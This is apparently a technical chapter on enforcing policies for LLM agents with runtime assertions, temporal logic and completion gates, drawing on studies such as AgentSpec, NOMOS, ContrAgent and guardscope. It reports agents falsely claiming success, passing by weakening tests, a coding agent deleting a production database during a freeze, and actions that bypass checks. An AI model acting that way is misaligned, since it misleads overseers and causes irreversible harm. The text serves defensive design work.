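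Whether an assertion is redundant depends on both the rule and the tool. The retail tools check an order's status, but they cannot check whether the customer agreed to the change. When Yu and colleagues ran their compiled rules in the retail setting, the confirmation rule accounted for 84% of the refusals. A developer can find out what a tool enforces by sending it forbidden calls in a test environment and seeing which fail.

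If the developer controls the tool, it is often best to put the rule inside the tool, where it applies to every program that calls it. An external assertion makes more sense when the tool belongs to another company, or when the rule should apply only to the agent because employees are allowed to make exceptions.

A rule that forbids an action outright needs no condition, because the developer can withhold the tool. Weng and colleagues call a rule enforced this way capability-bound. They found that only 25% of the constraints that called for a capability boundary had one. Developers had used a code check for another 40% and a prompt instruction for 8%, which leaves about a quarter with no matching constraint. In OpenManus, for instance, a component that makes plans can also delete them.

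Across the 40 systems, developers enforced 78% of the constraints they had written, either in code or by withholding a capability. They left the rest to the prompt, including many that needed no judgement, such as 268 constraints on the form of a reply in 27 systems. TradingAgents, a financial analysis system, prompts its model for at most eight market indicators with exact names. Its code checks only that the reply contains a tool call, although a few more lines could check the number of indicators and their names.

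Code that checks a model's reply often tests the wrong thing. Weng and colleagues treat a condition on the reply as a postcondition of the model call. The same condition is a precondition of the tool call that follows, so their figures are directly relevant to runtime assertions. They judged 72% of the required postconditions to be missing, incomplete or too weak. The most common mechanisms after a model call extract the usable part of a reply (557 cases) or handle errors and retries (479). Checks that a value is on an approved list or within a range appear only 114 times.

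STORM, a system that writes research articles, asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and expects "Yes." or "No." in return. The code rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No", so it treats a lower-case "no" or a refusal to answer as approval. In all five test runs of JARVIS, a general-purpose assistant, the model deepseek-v4-flash chose a tool that was not among the candidates it had received, even with no attacker. Looking up the tool's name in the list of candidates would have caught the error.

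Developers don't seem to add stronger protection where a model's output decides what the program does next, even though the stakes are higher there. In those cases, 20.5% of constraints were prompt-only, compared with 22.1% elsewhere. In 18 of the 23 systems that allowed a comparison, these outputs had no stronger protection than others.

### AgentSpec's rule language

Once a system has dozens of checks, a common format makes them easier to read and change. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a small language for this purpose. Each rule names a trigger, a list of conditions to check and one or more responses to enforce. The airline's cancellation policy becomes two rules in this notation:

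```
rule @cancel_after_flying
trigger cancel_reservation
check
    has_flown_segment
enforce
    stop
end

rule @cancel_without_ground
trigger cancel_reservation
check
    !booked_within_24_hours
    !cancelled_by_airline
    !is_business_class
    !insurance_covers_reason
enforce
    llm_self_examine
end
```

The trigger can be an action the agent is about to take, a change in the state or the end of the task. A developer can add events for a particular field, such as a red light for a self-driving car. The rule fires only if every condition under `check` is true, and the exclamation mark means "not". The conditions describe a violation, whereas the function `check` above described what is permitted. A customer can be ineligible either by having flown or by having no ground for cancelling. Each case needs its own rule because the conditions in a list can be combined with "and" but not "or".

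AgentSpec has four responses:

- `stop` ends the task.
- `user_inspection` asks the user whether to proceed.
- `invoke_action` runs an action that the developer chose in advance.
- `llm_self_examine` tells the model which rule it violated and lets it plan a different action.

A rule can list several actions, so `@cancel_after_flying` could transfer the customer to an employee before it stops. For an airline, `user_inspection` would have to ask an employee, because the agent's user is the customer, who would approve an ineligible cancellation.

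The conditions are Python functions. AgentSpec standardises when they run and what happens afterwards, but someone still has to write each function, such as `booked_within_24_hours`, correctly. AgentSpec connects to LangChain, a common framework for building agents, and intercepts the agent's loop before an action, after its result and at the end of the task. Evaluating the conditions took one to three milliseconds on average, in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds.

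Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent, without naming the language models behind them. The first was a coding agent that received 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. It tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs, or 79% (calculated from the results by category). The paper reports over 90%. The gap seems to come from two categories with 58 programs, none of which the rules flagged. Those programs turned out not to contain the flaw that the instruction had asked for, and without them the share rises to 91%. The researchers also read the flagged programs in the role of the user and judged 58 of the 333 (about 17%) harmless.

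The household-robot agent received dangerous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without rules, it carried out between 0% and 79% of them, depending on the type of hazard. With 12 rules, it carried out none. One rule, which allows pouring only onto objects on an approved list, prevented 96 of the 250 dangerous scenarios. The rules also slightly reduced success on safe tasks, from 58.6% to 54.3%.

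For driving, the team used Apollo, an autonomous driving system, with rules adapted from earlier work. The car complied with traffic law in every run of eight scenarios where it had previously broken the law or become stuck. This test is weaker evidence about AI agents because the rules adjusted the settings of Apollo's motion planner and did not screen a language model's tool calls. In all three tests, the rules targeted hazards that the researchers already knew about, so the results show that AgentSpec can enforce a known rule, but not that a developer would think of the right rules.

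Progent's rules are narrower. As Yu and colleagues describe it, Progent checks every call against symbolic rules on the tool's name and arguments. Such rules suit limits that are visible in the call, such as a maximum payment or a list of approved recipients. They would not be enough for the airline's cancellation rule, because the cancellation call's only argument is a reservation number.

A developer can write Progent's rules, or a language model can generate them for each request. Generated rules are less precise when the request leaves out a detail. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill stored in a file, the request does not name the recipient's account, so a rule based on it cannot restrict the payment to that account.

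### Drafting rules with a language model

Writing rules by hand takes time, so Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 write them. They gave it a description of the agent and its tools, three sample rules and, for the coding and robot agents, a tenth of the risky cases as examples. The model wrote the rules and the Python functions behind them. The paper reports that the generated rules for the household robot had a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%.

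These numbers are uncertain because the paper also describes 95.56% as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, which is recall, yet it reports recall as 70.96%. The two descriptions cannot both be right. In the same experiment, the rules caught 87.26% of risky programs for the coding agent and succeeded in five of eight scenarios for the car, although o1 had no examples for the car. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, when Wang and colleagues called o1 the state of the art, so the mistakes are more informative than the percentages.

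Some rules were too narrow. Asked to protect configuration files, o1 listed the files in its examples and missed similar ones. A rule about heating unsuitable objects did not cover a kettle full of wine. A speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane. Other rules were too broad. Told to prevent accidents with liquids, o1 banned pouring, which would stop the robot from watering a plant. To prevent collisions, it made the car brake abruptly whenever an obstacle came within five metres, while the human-written rule adjusted the following distance. All of these rules run without an error, so only tests or a careful reader would reveal the problems.

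NOMOS gives the model less freedom. People first write a fixed vocabulary of conditions, 34 across τ²-bench's three settings, and the code that evaluates each one. The model then matches policy sentences to these conditions and selects which tools each rule should guard. For cancellations, it attaches the condition `cancellation_ineligible` to `cancel_reservation` instead of writing the date arithmetic itself.

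The compilation has four passes. First, ordinary code splits the policy into clauses. Second, a language model, the open-weight gemma-4-26B, turns each clause into candidate rules by completing the phrase "block when", using only conditions from the vocabulary. When the model could phrase rules freely, it sometimes blocked the permitted case and allowed the forbidden one, and Yu and colleagues report that the fixed phrase eliminated this error. The model repeats the extraction five times, and a rule is kept only if it appears in a majority of the runs. Third, code checks the candidates for defects. Fourth, code writes out the remaining rules, each with the policy sentence it came from.

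The search for defects needs only a few facts about each rule. Let p be the rule's condition and T the set of tools it guards. Let Enable(p) be the tools that can lift the block, Reads(p) the arguments that p inspects, and Params(t) the arguments that tool t accepts. Three of the checks are then:

1. If Enable(p) is not empty but none of its tools exists in this setting, reject the rule.
2. If Reads(p) is not empty, remove from T every tool t for which Reads(p) ∩ Params(t) = ∅.
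3. Remove from T every tool in Enable(p), and reject the rule if T is now empty.

The retail policy shows what the third check prevents. It requires the agent to identify the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had done so. This included the two lookup tools that identify customers, so no conversation could have got past that point. The software removed those two tools from the rule and kept the rest.

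Yu and colleagues counted these defects:

| Defect in the candidate rule | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tool that would lift the block | 0 | 4 |
| Demands confirmation for tools that only read | 5 | 0 |
| Reads an argument that the tool does not take | 8 | 1 |
| No tool in the setting can lift the block | 5 | 0 |
| Covers all tools and cannot be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
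| Total | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) |

After repairs, rejections, the vote and the merging of duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. To test the effect of the checks, the team compiled another set of candidates with every check switched off. In that set, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work. Checking was still necessary with a larger commercial model. One of its airline rules required authentication in a setting with no tool for it, and would have blocked all 14 tools.

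"Verified" in NOMOS's subtitle means only that checks have shown each rule can work. The checks don't establish that a rule matches the policy, and because they examine rules one at a time, two rules can pass and still block each other's tools.

NOMOS looks for rules that run but forbid the wrong thing by replaying them on recorded runs of an agent that had no rules. For each pair of rule and tool, it calculates the share of calls in successful runs that the rule would have refused, and flags the pair if that share reaches 90%. In a telecom setting, the policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model drafted a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is when the agent should send them. In the replay, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 legitimate-looking requests, which exposed the mistake. The same condition, attached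 to a tool that restores a suspended phone line, would have refused none of 44 calls, so the developer could repair the first pair and keep the second.

A 90% threshold will catch only rules that are almost always wrong, so a rule that refuses a third of legitimate calls would pass. The replay also doesn't test how the agent would react to a refusal. A successful run can include calls that broke the policy without affecting the final score.

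The form of a rule also determines what happens when a fact is missing. NOMOS can block a call while a condition holds, as with basic economy, or until a condition holds, as with confirmation. If the software has no record of the fact, a "block while" rule lets the call through and a "block until" rule blocks it. The compiler therefore prefers "block until" for confirmations and authorisations.

On the airline benchmark, the compiled rules performed about as well as the 16 written by hand. The company Yu and colleagues work for has published the rules but not the compiler or the code behind the conditions, so outsiders cannot reproduce the rules.

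### Reviewing the rules

The last step is human review, and one of NOMOS's airline rules shows why code checks cannot replace it. The policy says basic economy flights cannot be modified, so NOMOS produced a rule that blocks `update_reservation_flights` for every basic economy booking. But the same tool also handles cabin upgrades on existing flights, which another clause permits even in basic economy. In a replay of successful runs, the rule blocked 15 calls that changed only the cabin, at least four of which the policy permitted.

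The hand-written reference contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets of rules could not reveal it. The correct condition compares the proposed flights with the booked ones and blocks the call only if they differ. Someone who handles bookings would probably know this at once, while a programmer reading one sentence at a time could easily miss it. It helps to give the reviewer the policy sentence, the tools the rule applies to, and an example of a call it allows and one it blocks.

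Reviewers also need to look for missing rules. The model drafted candidate rules from six of the airline policy's eight sections and eight of the retail policy's twelve. Some of the other sections may contain nothing that a check on tool calls could enforce, but a sentence that the model overlooks produces no error or warning. The reviewer therefore has to go through the policy sentence by sentence and match each one to the rule that enforces it or record why it has none.

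## Writing assertions about the history of a run

To enforce a rule like the airline's confirmation rule, software must store some information about what happened earlier in the run, because the call and the current state aren't enough. Two runs can reach the same call to cancel JK9O19 with the same database, but the rule permits the call only in the run where the customer has agreed to it.

The table gives four common rules that need memory.

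| Rule | Proposed call | Permitted if | Forbidden if | What to remember |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person must approve each deletion | Delete file A | Someone approved deleting A | Nobody did | The approved files |
| The agent must read a record before changing it | Change JK9O19 | The agent has looked it up | It has not | The records it has read |
| At most 1,000 a day to one recipient | Transfer 300 to Ana | Ana has received 600 today | Ana has received 800 today | Each recipient's total for the day |
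| Send nothing after the user revokes access | Send an email | Access still stands | The user has revoked it | One yes-or-no flag |

The software rarely has to keep the whole trace. If a database already records the fact an assertion needs, as a bank's ledger records the day's transfers, the developer can write an ordinary state check that queries it.

Agents break rules about order even in runs that look successful. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) checked recorded τ²-bench runs against 37 policy rules that depend only on tool names, arguments and the order of calls. In 46% of the telecom runs that OpenAI's 2025 model o4-mini passed, the agent acted before looking up the customer's data usage.

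### Previous, once and since

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about sequences of events. A check that runs before an action can only look back, so it uses past-time operators. Let P and Q be conditions that are true or false at each step of the run. Three operators cover most rules:

- "previous P" is true at step t if P was true at step t − 1. At the first step it is false.
- "once P" is true at step t if P is true at t or was true at any earlier step.
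- "P since Q" is true at step t if Q was true at some step up to t and P has been true at every step after it.

Suppose that once an office assistant has read a web page from outside the company, it must ask the user to confirm before sending an email, because the page may contain a prompt injection. The table shows two operators over a short run.

| Step | Event | once (user confirms) | (no outside reading) since (user confirms) |
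|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user confirms the email | True | True |
| 2 | The agent reads an outside page | True | False |
| 3 | The agent proposes to send the email | True | False |
| 4 | The user confirms again | True | True |
| 5 | The agent proposes the email again | True | True |

A rule written with "once" would allow the email at step 3, although the page may have changed what the agent wrote after the user confirmed. A rule written with "since" would block the email until step 5.

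It is easy to write the weaker rule by accident. Xiao and colleagues list four rules that a check on single calls will miss, and one of them is that a send after reading untrusted content needs a new confirmation. The formula they print for it says only that no send may come before the first confirmation. It doesn't mention the reading, so it would allow the email at step 3. It would also block an email from an agent that had read nothing untrusted. A formula closer to the English is:

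send → (not once untrusted_read) or ((not untrusted_read) since confirm)

The arrow means "if … then". The software evaluates the formula at every step and blocks any send for which the right-hand side is false.

These operators are cheap to evaluate because their value at each step depends only on the current event and their value one step earlier:

once_t = P_t or once_{t−1}

since_t = Q_t or (P_t and since_{t−1})

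Both start as false. The software therefore stores one bit per operator, and the work per step does not grow with the length of the run.

A time window limits how long an event counts after it happens. Kekatos and colleagues give as examples a consent that is valid for 24 hours and a limit of three actions by a device in six hours. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a related framework for an agent that plans medical evacuations. An aircraft may launch only if someone gave clearance and launch authority within a set period, and an urgent casualty must have entered the system within the past hour.

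Windows require a trustworthy time for each event and a careful definition of what counts as one event. A single tool call can make several facts true at once, for instance when it opens a data channel and moves a record into it. If the software enters those facts as successive steps, a window measured in steps covers fewer calls than the developer intended. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues point out that this mistake makes the windows drift without raising an error.

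### Approval for the same object

Kekatos and colleagues write the rule about approval before deletion as follows, with slightly different names here:

□ ∀a (destroyed(a) → ♦ approved(a))

The box □ means "at every step", ∀a means "for every object a", and the diamond ♦ is the operator "once". The formula means that at every step, any object being destroyed was approved earlier.

The letter a appears on both sides of the arrow, so the approval must be for the same thing the agent destroys. Suppose the user approves deleting file A and the agent then proposes to delete file B. With a = B, the left side is true and the right side is false, so the software blocks the call. Without the letter, the rule would require only that the user had approved something before the agent destroyed anything, so approving A would allow the agent to delete any file.

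To enforce the rule in code, the software keeps a set of approved objects. It adds an object when someone approves it and checks the set when the agent proposes a deletion. Agent-C, the system described in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), also links a call to an earlier one, using a predicate called Before that can compare the current call with the earlier call's inputs and outputs.

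Simplified rules often lose the link between an approval and the object it covers. To apply the same rules to many tools, Kekatos and colleagues first reduced each call to a type and dropped its arguments. One of their recorded runs has four calls: a database search, a read, a request to confirm a deletion, and the deletion. Their software turned these into an approval followed by a destruction, both labelled with the run's number, and correctly raised no alarm. It would also have raised no alarm if the confirmation had been for a different record. They therefore treat the version of the rule that names the object as a necessary refinement. In the evacuation framework, permission to share a medical record names both the casualty and the partner organisation, so permission for one casualty does not cover another.

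Sometimes a name is not enough. An approval to pay a bill should identify the recipient and the amount, or the agent could obtain approval for 40 and pay 4,000. "Once" also never expires, so a single approval would license the same payment any number of times. For a payment p, the operator "since" makes the approval valid for one use:

paid(p) → previous ((not paid(p)) since approved(p))

In words, someone approved p before this step and the agent has not paid it since. The assertion needs "previous" here too, because "once" and "since" both count the present step. Without it, a tool that recorded an approval and made the payment in the same call would approve its own payment.

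An assertion that checks for approval is reliable only if the software correctly identifies which events are approvals. Kekatos and colleagues recognised approvals by words in tool names, and their first list included "ack", which also matched unrelated Slack tools. A developer who controls the system can avoid guessing by having the approval form write a dedicated event that the agent cannot produce.

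### A daily cap

A spending cap needs a sum. Let c be the limit, v the amount of the proposed transfer, and spent(k, d) the total that recipient k has already received on day d. Ray's test allows the transfer only if

spent(k, d) + v ≤ c

and the software then adds v to the total. With a limit of 1,000, four transfers to the same recipient on one day give these results.

| Proposed transfer | Already sent | Sum to test | Result | Total afterwards |
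|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 600 | Allow | 600 |
| 300 | 600 | 900 | Allow | 900 |
| 200 | 900 | 1,100 | Refuse | 900 |
| 100 | 900 | 1,000 | Allow | 1,000 |

The refused transfer moved no money, so the total stays at 900 and the last transfer of 100 is still within the limit. A limit of 1,000 on each call would have allowed all four transfers, for a total of 1,200.

The cap's protection depends on which transfers count toward the total. Ray keeps a separate total for each recipient and calendar day, using a trusted clock to determine the day. Such a cap would still let the agent send 1,000 at 11:59 p.m. and another 1,000 at 12:01 a.m. It would also let an attacker with ten accounts receive 10,000 in a day. A rolling 24-hour window closes the midnight gap but requires the software to store the time and amount of each recent transfer. A second cap on the sum over all recipients limits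 how much an attacker can receive through many accounts.

The past-time operators cannot express such sums. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that past-time logic in its basic form works only with true and false and cannot add up numbers. A small count can still be built from the operators. For example,

transfer and previous once (transfer and previous once transfer)

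is true exactly when the agent proposes at least its third transfer. For amounts of money this would be hopeless, so *SoK* recommends a logic with sums or a language for numeric streams. ContrAgent, the system that Xiao and colleagues built, keeps the total in a separate counter. The formula sees only whether the counter is within its limit.

The kind of counter also affects whether a developer can check, before using a set of rules, that they can ever block anything. Rules that never can are presumably a mistake. Ray proves that a program can always answer this question if the counters only go up, each rule compares a counter with a fixed limit, and some further conditions hold, including that no recipient's total depends on another's. The answer may take a long time to compute. If the rules can also lower two counters and compare them with zero, no program can answer the question for every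 set of rules, because two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program.

A cap that subtracts refunds uses a counter that can go down. Enforcing it is still simple arithmetic, but Ray's guarantee no longer covers the analysis. A developer who wants to keep the guarantee can leave refunds out of the total, but the cap will then refuse some transfers that subtracting refunds would have allowed.

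### Which rules a check can enforce

All the rules so far are safety properties, which means that a run breaks them at a particular moment and nothing afterwards can repair the violation. If the agent deletes a file without approval, the violation happens at that step. Ray starts from Fred Schneider's 2000 result that a monitor which watches a program run and steps in at a forbidden action can enforce only safety properties.

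Ray extends this to agents that call tools. The extension isn't automatic, because a tool call may be irreversible and can contain any recipient or amount, so the set of possible actions is infinite. The theorem concerns a gate, meaning software that sees the actions carried out so far and the proposed one, and then allows the proposal, blocks it or replaces it. A gate enforces a rule if it has two properties:

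- Soundness: every run that results from the gate's decisions obeys the rule.
- Transparency: if the agent proposes a run that obeys the rule, the gate lets every action through unchanged.

A history is "good" if some continuation of it obeys the rule. Under the theorem, a gate can enforce a rule that at least one run obeys if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can use the data it can store and look up to determine whether a history is good.

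One direction of the proof shows how to build the gate. The gate keeps an up-to-date record of the run and blocks any action that would make the history bad. It is sound because a run can break a safety property only by reaching a bad history, and the gate allows only good ones. It never interferes with a run that obeys the property, because such a run never reaches a bad history.

For the other direction, suppose the rule is not a safety property. Then there is a run x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on that breaks the rule even though each of its opening parts is also the opening part of some run that obeys it. Let the agent propose this run one action at a time:

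1. At step t, the gate has allowed x₁ to x_{t−1} and now sees x_t.
2. Some run that obeys the rule begins with exactly the same t actions.
3. Transparency requires the gate to allow x_t in that run.
4. The gate decides from the history and the proposal, which are identical in both runs, so it also allows x_t here.
5. This holds at every step, so the whole forbidden run gets through and the gate is not sound.

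The requirement on what the gate can store follows from the same idea. A gate that enforces a rule allows every action in a good history and intervenes at the first step that would make the history bad, so it also tests whether a history is good.

The proof depends on the strong meaning of soundness used here. Ray's written definition requires only that a run never reach a bad history. Under that definition, a gate that allowed everything would count as enforcing any rule that a run can always still satisfy later, so the theorem would be false. Rewording the definition easily fixes this flaw, but the flaw matters for the case Ray uses to show the limit.

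A transparent gate cannot enforce the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. A run in which the agent pays and then confirms obeys the rule, so the gate has to allow the payment. But the agent may then never send the confirmation, and the gate cannot take the money back. Blocking the payment or replacing it with something else would interfere with an agent that was about to confirm. Deciding at random doesn't help either, because the gate would sometimes block an agent that would have confirmed and sometimes allow a payment that is never confirmed.

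In older theoretical work, Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker described monitors that can hold an action back and release it later. Such a monitor would queue the payment until the confirmation arrived, then let both through. Ray's gate has to decide at once, because the tool acts as soon as it receives the call and the payment can't be reversed.

A developer can often change the system or the rule so that the theorem is no longer an obstacle. If the confirmation means the customer's consent, the rule should require it before the payment, which makes the rule a safety property. If it means a receipt, ordinary code can make the payment and send the receipt in one tool, so that sending the receipt no longer depends on the model. Some payment services also let a program create a payment and complete it later, which makes queuing possible again. An operator can also give up transparency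 and forbid the agent from making any payments.

The theorem also takes the answers to the gate's look-ups as correct, so a check that relies on a fallible judge will achieve less.

### Obligations that stay open

An agent can fulfill some duties, such as sending a receipt or returning a borrowed credential, only after the action that creates them. A check cannot guarantee that the agent will fulfill these duties, but software can track them and report any left undone when the run ends. ContrAgent does this with the same formulas it uses to block calls.

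A contract in ContrAgent has two parts. The assumption states what the agent's surroundings must provide, for example a policy service that returns valid authorisations. The guarantee states what the agent must do if the assumption holds. After each event, the contract has one of three verdicts:

- IDLE means that the assumption has failed for good, so the agent no longer owes the guarantee.
- FAIL means that the agent has broken the guarantee for good.
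- ACTIVE means that neither has happened, although a duty may still be open.

For example, a guarantee might require the agent to send a confirmation message after every refund. The verdict is ACTIVE before any refund and stays ACTIVE after one, because the agent can still send the message. Sending it closes the duty. Just before the session ends, ContrAgent prompts the agent to fulfill every open duty. If the agent still doesn't send the message, the final verdict is FAIL.

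Xiao and colleagues prove that for a safety property, if the assumption holds, the final verdict is FAIL exactly when the verdict was already FAIL at some point during the run, so the final verdict adds nothing. In their example, the agent proposes a refund of 50 when the limit is 42. The contract fails as soon as the agent proposes the refund, and the software blocks it. The duty to send the confirmation message, however, can fail only when the session ends and the message still hasn't been sent.

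A developer can make the duty stricter by requiring the confirmation to be the agent's next action after the refund. ContrAgent then rejects any other call. The agent can still stop without confirming, which leaves the duty unmet, because software can block other calls but cannot make a model produce the required one.

Judging duties at the end of a run requires defining when the run ends. A customer may close the chat, the program may crash, or a background agent may run for weeks. In practice, an operator needs a deadline for each kind of duty and a job outside the agent that checks for overdue ones. Otherwise, a duty can stay open forever without anyone noticing.

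Duties can also conflict with prohibitions. If a user revokes access after a refund but before the confirmation, the rule against sending anything blocks the message that the other rule requires. ContrAgent tests in advance whether all its contracts can be satisfied together, but this pair would pass because a run without refunds satisfies both. ContrAgent also checks each contract separately, so the confirmation contract would stay ACTIVE until the session ended and then fail. Someone has to decide beforehand which rule takes priority, for instance by letting the operator's own software send the message.

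Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, a benchmark in which agents follow written operating procedures in seven customer-service settings, such as a bank and a library. They ran gemini-2.5-flash on 40 tasks per setting. The procedures permit the customer's goal in some tasks and forbid it in others.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task (median) |
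|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second model judging each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

With the weaker gemini-2.5-flash-lite, the version with the procedure in the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. ContrAgent completed 68% of permitted tasks, down from 90%, because the weaker model was worse at doing them.

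These favourable results are weaker evidence about memory than they seem. SOPBench supplies the procedures as structured constraints, and ContrAgent's contracts come from the same structure, so the test is little evidence of how well loose policy text can be turned into correct rules. On recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models, the same contracts caught only about 75% of the unsafe runs. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to missing rules. For every model, at least 74% of the violations caught concerned values and thresholds, and many of those rules probably need no history at all. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of the company's open-source software. Nobody has yet reported an independent test.

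### Evidence before a task counts as done

Most agents end a run by reporting that they have finished. In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the harness should accept a task as complete only if the run contains evidence that someone specified in advance. They reason that models often claim success falsely, that training has not made their reports reliable, and that many tasks leave traces ordinary software can check without trusting the model.

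They distinguish hard from soft evidence. Evidence is hard if a deterministic program can check it against an outside source, such as a fresh run of a test suite, a comparison of two database snapshots or a search for a cited court case. A model's explanation of why its answer is right is soft, because it helps only someone who already trusts the model. A failed test run is also hard evidence, so the condition has to require that the tests pass.

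This proposal fits the enforceability theorem well. Marking a task as complete is an action, and the harness controls it. The condition on that action looks back:

task_complete → for every payment p: (once paid(p)) → (once confirmed(p))

A gate can't guarantee that a confirmation follows every payment, but it can block the agent from closing a case while any payment lacks one. This rule about closing the case is a safety property, even though the requirement to confirm every payment isn't. The rule gives a weaker guarantee because the agent may leave the case open forever. For the airline, the harness could record a cancellation as done only once its postcondition holds.

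Ng and colleagues' main example is an agent that repairs a bug. The harness accepts the repair if a saved change exists, the change isn't empty and the test suite finishes without an error:

```
exists(commit) && test_exit_code(commit) == 0 && diff(commit) is non-empty
```

These conditions would catch an agent that claims to have fixed the bug without changing anything or without passing the tests, but they are weaker than Ng and colleagues suggest. Their example allows the agent to write to test directories, and the printed condition doesn't compare the tests with the originals, so an agent could pass by weakening a test. Running the suite from a copy that the agent cannot edit would prevent this. A patch can also fix the bug and pass every test but contain code that leaks a password, unless a test checks for leaks. This contradicts Ng and colleagues' claim that an agent could not produce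 a valid test run for a patch that steals data.

The evidence also has to match the claim. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, which Ng and colleagues cite, examined repairs that had passed a benchmark's selected tests. When the researchers also ran the developers' other tests, 7.8% of the repairs failed. Unreliable tests can pass bad repairs and fail good ones, and Ng and colleagues accept that a gate built on them will make wrong decisions.

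To show that the problem is common, they collected 32 cases of false completion, one of them disputed. In 13 the model had invented something, as when a lawyer filed a brief with six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. They then judged which single piece of evidence would have exposed each case:

| Evidence that would have exposed the false claim | Cases |
|---|---|
| Looking up a citation | 8 |
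| A captured log | 8 |
| A test run | 7 |
| A person's approval | 5 |
| The state of an outside system | 3 |
| A screenshot | 1 |

The list shows that simple checks could have exposed many different failures. But Ng and colleagues selected known failures and decided afterwards what would have caught them, so the list is not evidence of how well such a gate works in use. They did not run any agent with a gate, so they did not measure how often it would reject finished work.

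Their audit of 12 agent systems found that, according to public documentation, 11 record tool outputs and 9 record changes to files, but only 2 make acceptance depend on such evidence. One is OSWorld, which is a benchmark rather than a product. The other is GitHub's Copilot coding agent, whose gate is only as good as the tests each developer has set up. Companies may have undocumented gates, so the true number could be higher. Much of the evidence already exists in these systems, so a developer who wants a gate mostly has to specify what evidence each kind of task must produce.

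Open-ended work is harder to write assertions for because nobody can list in advance what proves that an essay is good. Ng and colleagues would put the condition on any action with an outside effect, such as sending the essay to someone, and not on the writing itself. Sending requires a recipient, a text and an earlier approval linked to both, which the harness can check.

A gate at the end of a run also comes too late to prevent damage. Ng and colleagues cite a coding agent on Replit that deleted a production database during a freeze on changes and then created 4,000 fake users. Checking the database before acceptance would have exposed the false report, but only after the data was gone.

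## Placing the check and choosing the evidence it reads

A check can prevent damage only if it runs before the action takes effect, and it can decide correctly only if the facts it reads are true. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that evaluates formal rules before each action. Every guarantee of FORGE depends on the agent being unable to act without triggering this evaluation and on the rules reading true facts.

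### Four places for a check

A developer can put a check inside the tool, in the harness just before it executes a call, in a gateway, or in the operating system. A gateway is a separate program that relays requests from the harness to tool servers, programs that offer tools over a network or local connection.

| Place | What the check can read | Which actions reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the tool | The call's arguments and the tool's own database | Every call to that tool, from any program |
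| Harness, before dispatch | Tool name, arguments, the run's history, and any database the developer connects | Every call that the harness itself dispatches |
| Gateway | The content of each relayed request and the data sent with it | Calls to tool servers that the operator routes through it, from any agent |
| Operating system | Files opened, network addresses and process history | Most of what the agent's processes do, where the installed software intercepts it |

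Checking the airline's cancellation rule requires the reservation record, the flight data and the current time. A check in the tool, the harness or the gateway can use all of these if the developer gives it read access. Checking the confirmation rule also requires the conversation, which the harness has and the tool usually lacks. The operating system would record only that a process sent data to the tool server, so a check there could not distinguish the permitted cancellation at 15:00 from the forbidden one at 19:00. A check in the operating system is better suited to rules such as keeping a coding agent's writes inside one project folder, whichever program does the writing.

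A check inside the tool restricts every caller, including programs the tool's developer doesn't know about, whereas a check in a harness restricts only the agent running in it. In the PocketOS case, a confirmation step in the hosting provider's interface would have applied however the agent sent its deletion request.

### Measuring coverage

An agent that can run programs has many ways to act, and only some of them appear to the harness as tool calls. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, list 15 "action paths" from a model's decision to its effect, and eight designs for placing checks. They class each action as follows:

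- Checked: the action crosses a point where software evaluates the policy.
- Prevented: something outside the policy blocks the action, such as a network filter.
- Bypassed: the action meets neither and takes effect.

The next table counts the outcomes that they derived for each design. Some outcomes depend on how the operator configures the system.

| Design | Checked | Prevented | Depends on setup | Bypassed |
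|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for remote tool servers | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| The same, with direct network access blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Gateway for all tool servers, direct network access blocked | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| The harness's own permission system | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Permission system plus gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Policy engine inside the harness process | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
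| Operating-system kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Programs go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to reach files and the network. A check there covers the most paths but has the least information about each one. It receives a file path or a network address, without the tool's name or the session, and it also picks up activity from unrelated programs on the same machine. A check in the harness covers five paths and can read the tool, its arguments and the context of the session. Toyoda and colleagues classified products, mostly from documentation, and the largest group was gateways, which have narrow coverage.

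To test the table, they ran the same 15 actions under each design in a real harness called Pi. The software replayed the actions without a language model, while a separate sensor recorded what happened in the kernel. Comparing the sensor's record with the check's log shows whether actions logged as refused really did not happen, which cannot be proved from the log alone.

The 15 actions covered only four of the 15 paths: two kinds of tool-server call, operations that a tool performs directly, and direct network connections. The outcomes for the other 11 paths are based on analysis alone. The researchers developed the list of paths in discussions with two AI models, so it may be incomplete. None of the eight designs puts the check inside the tool.

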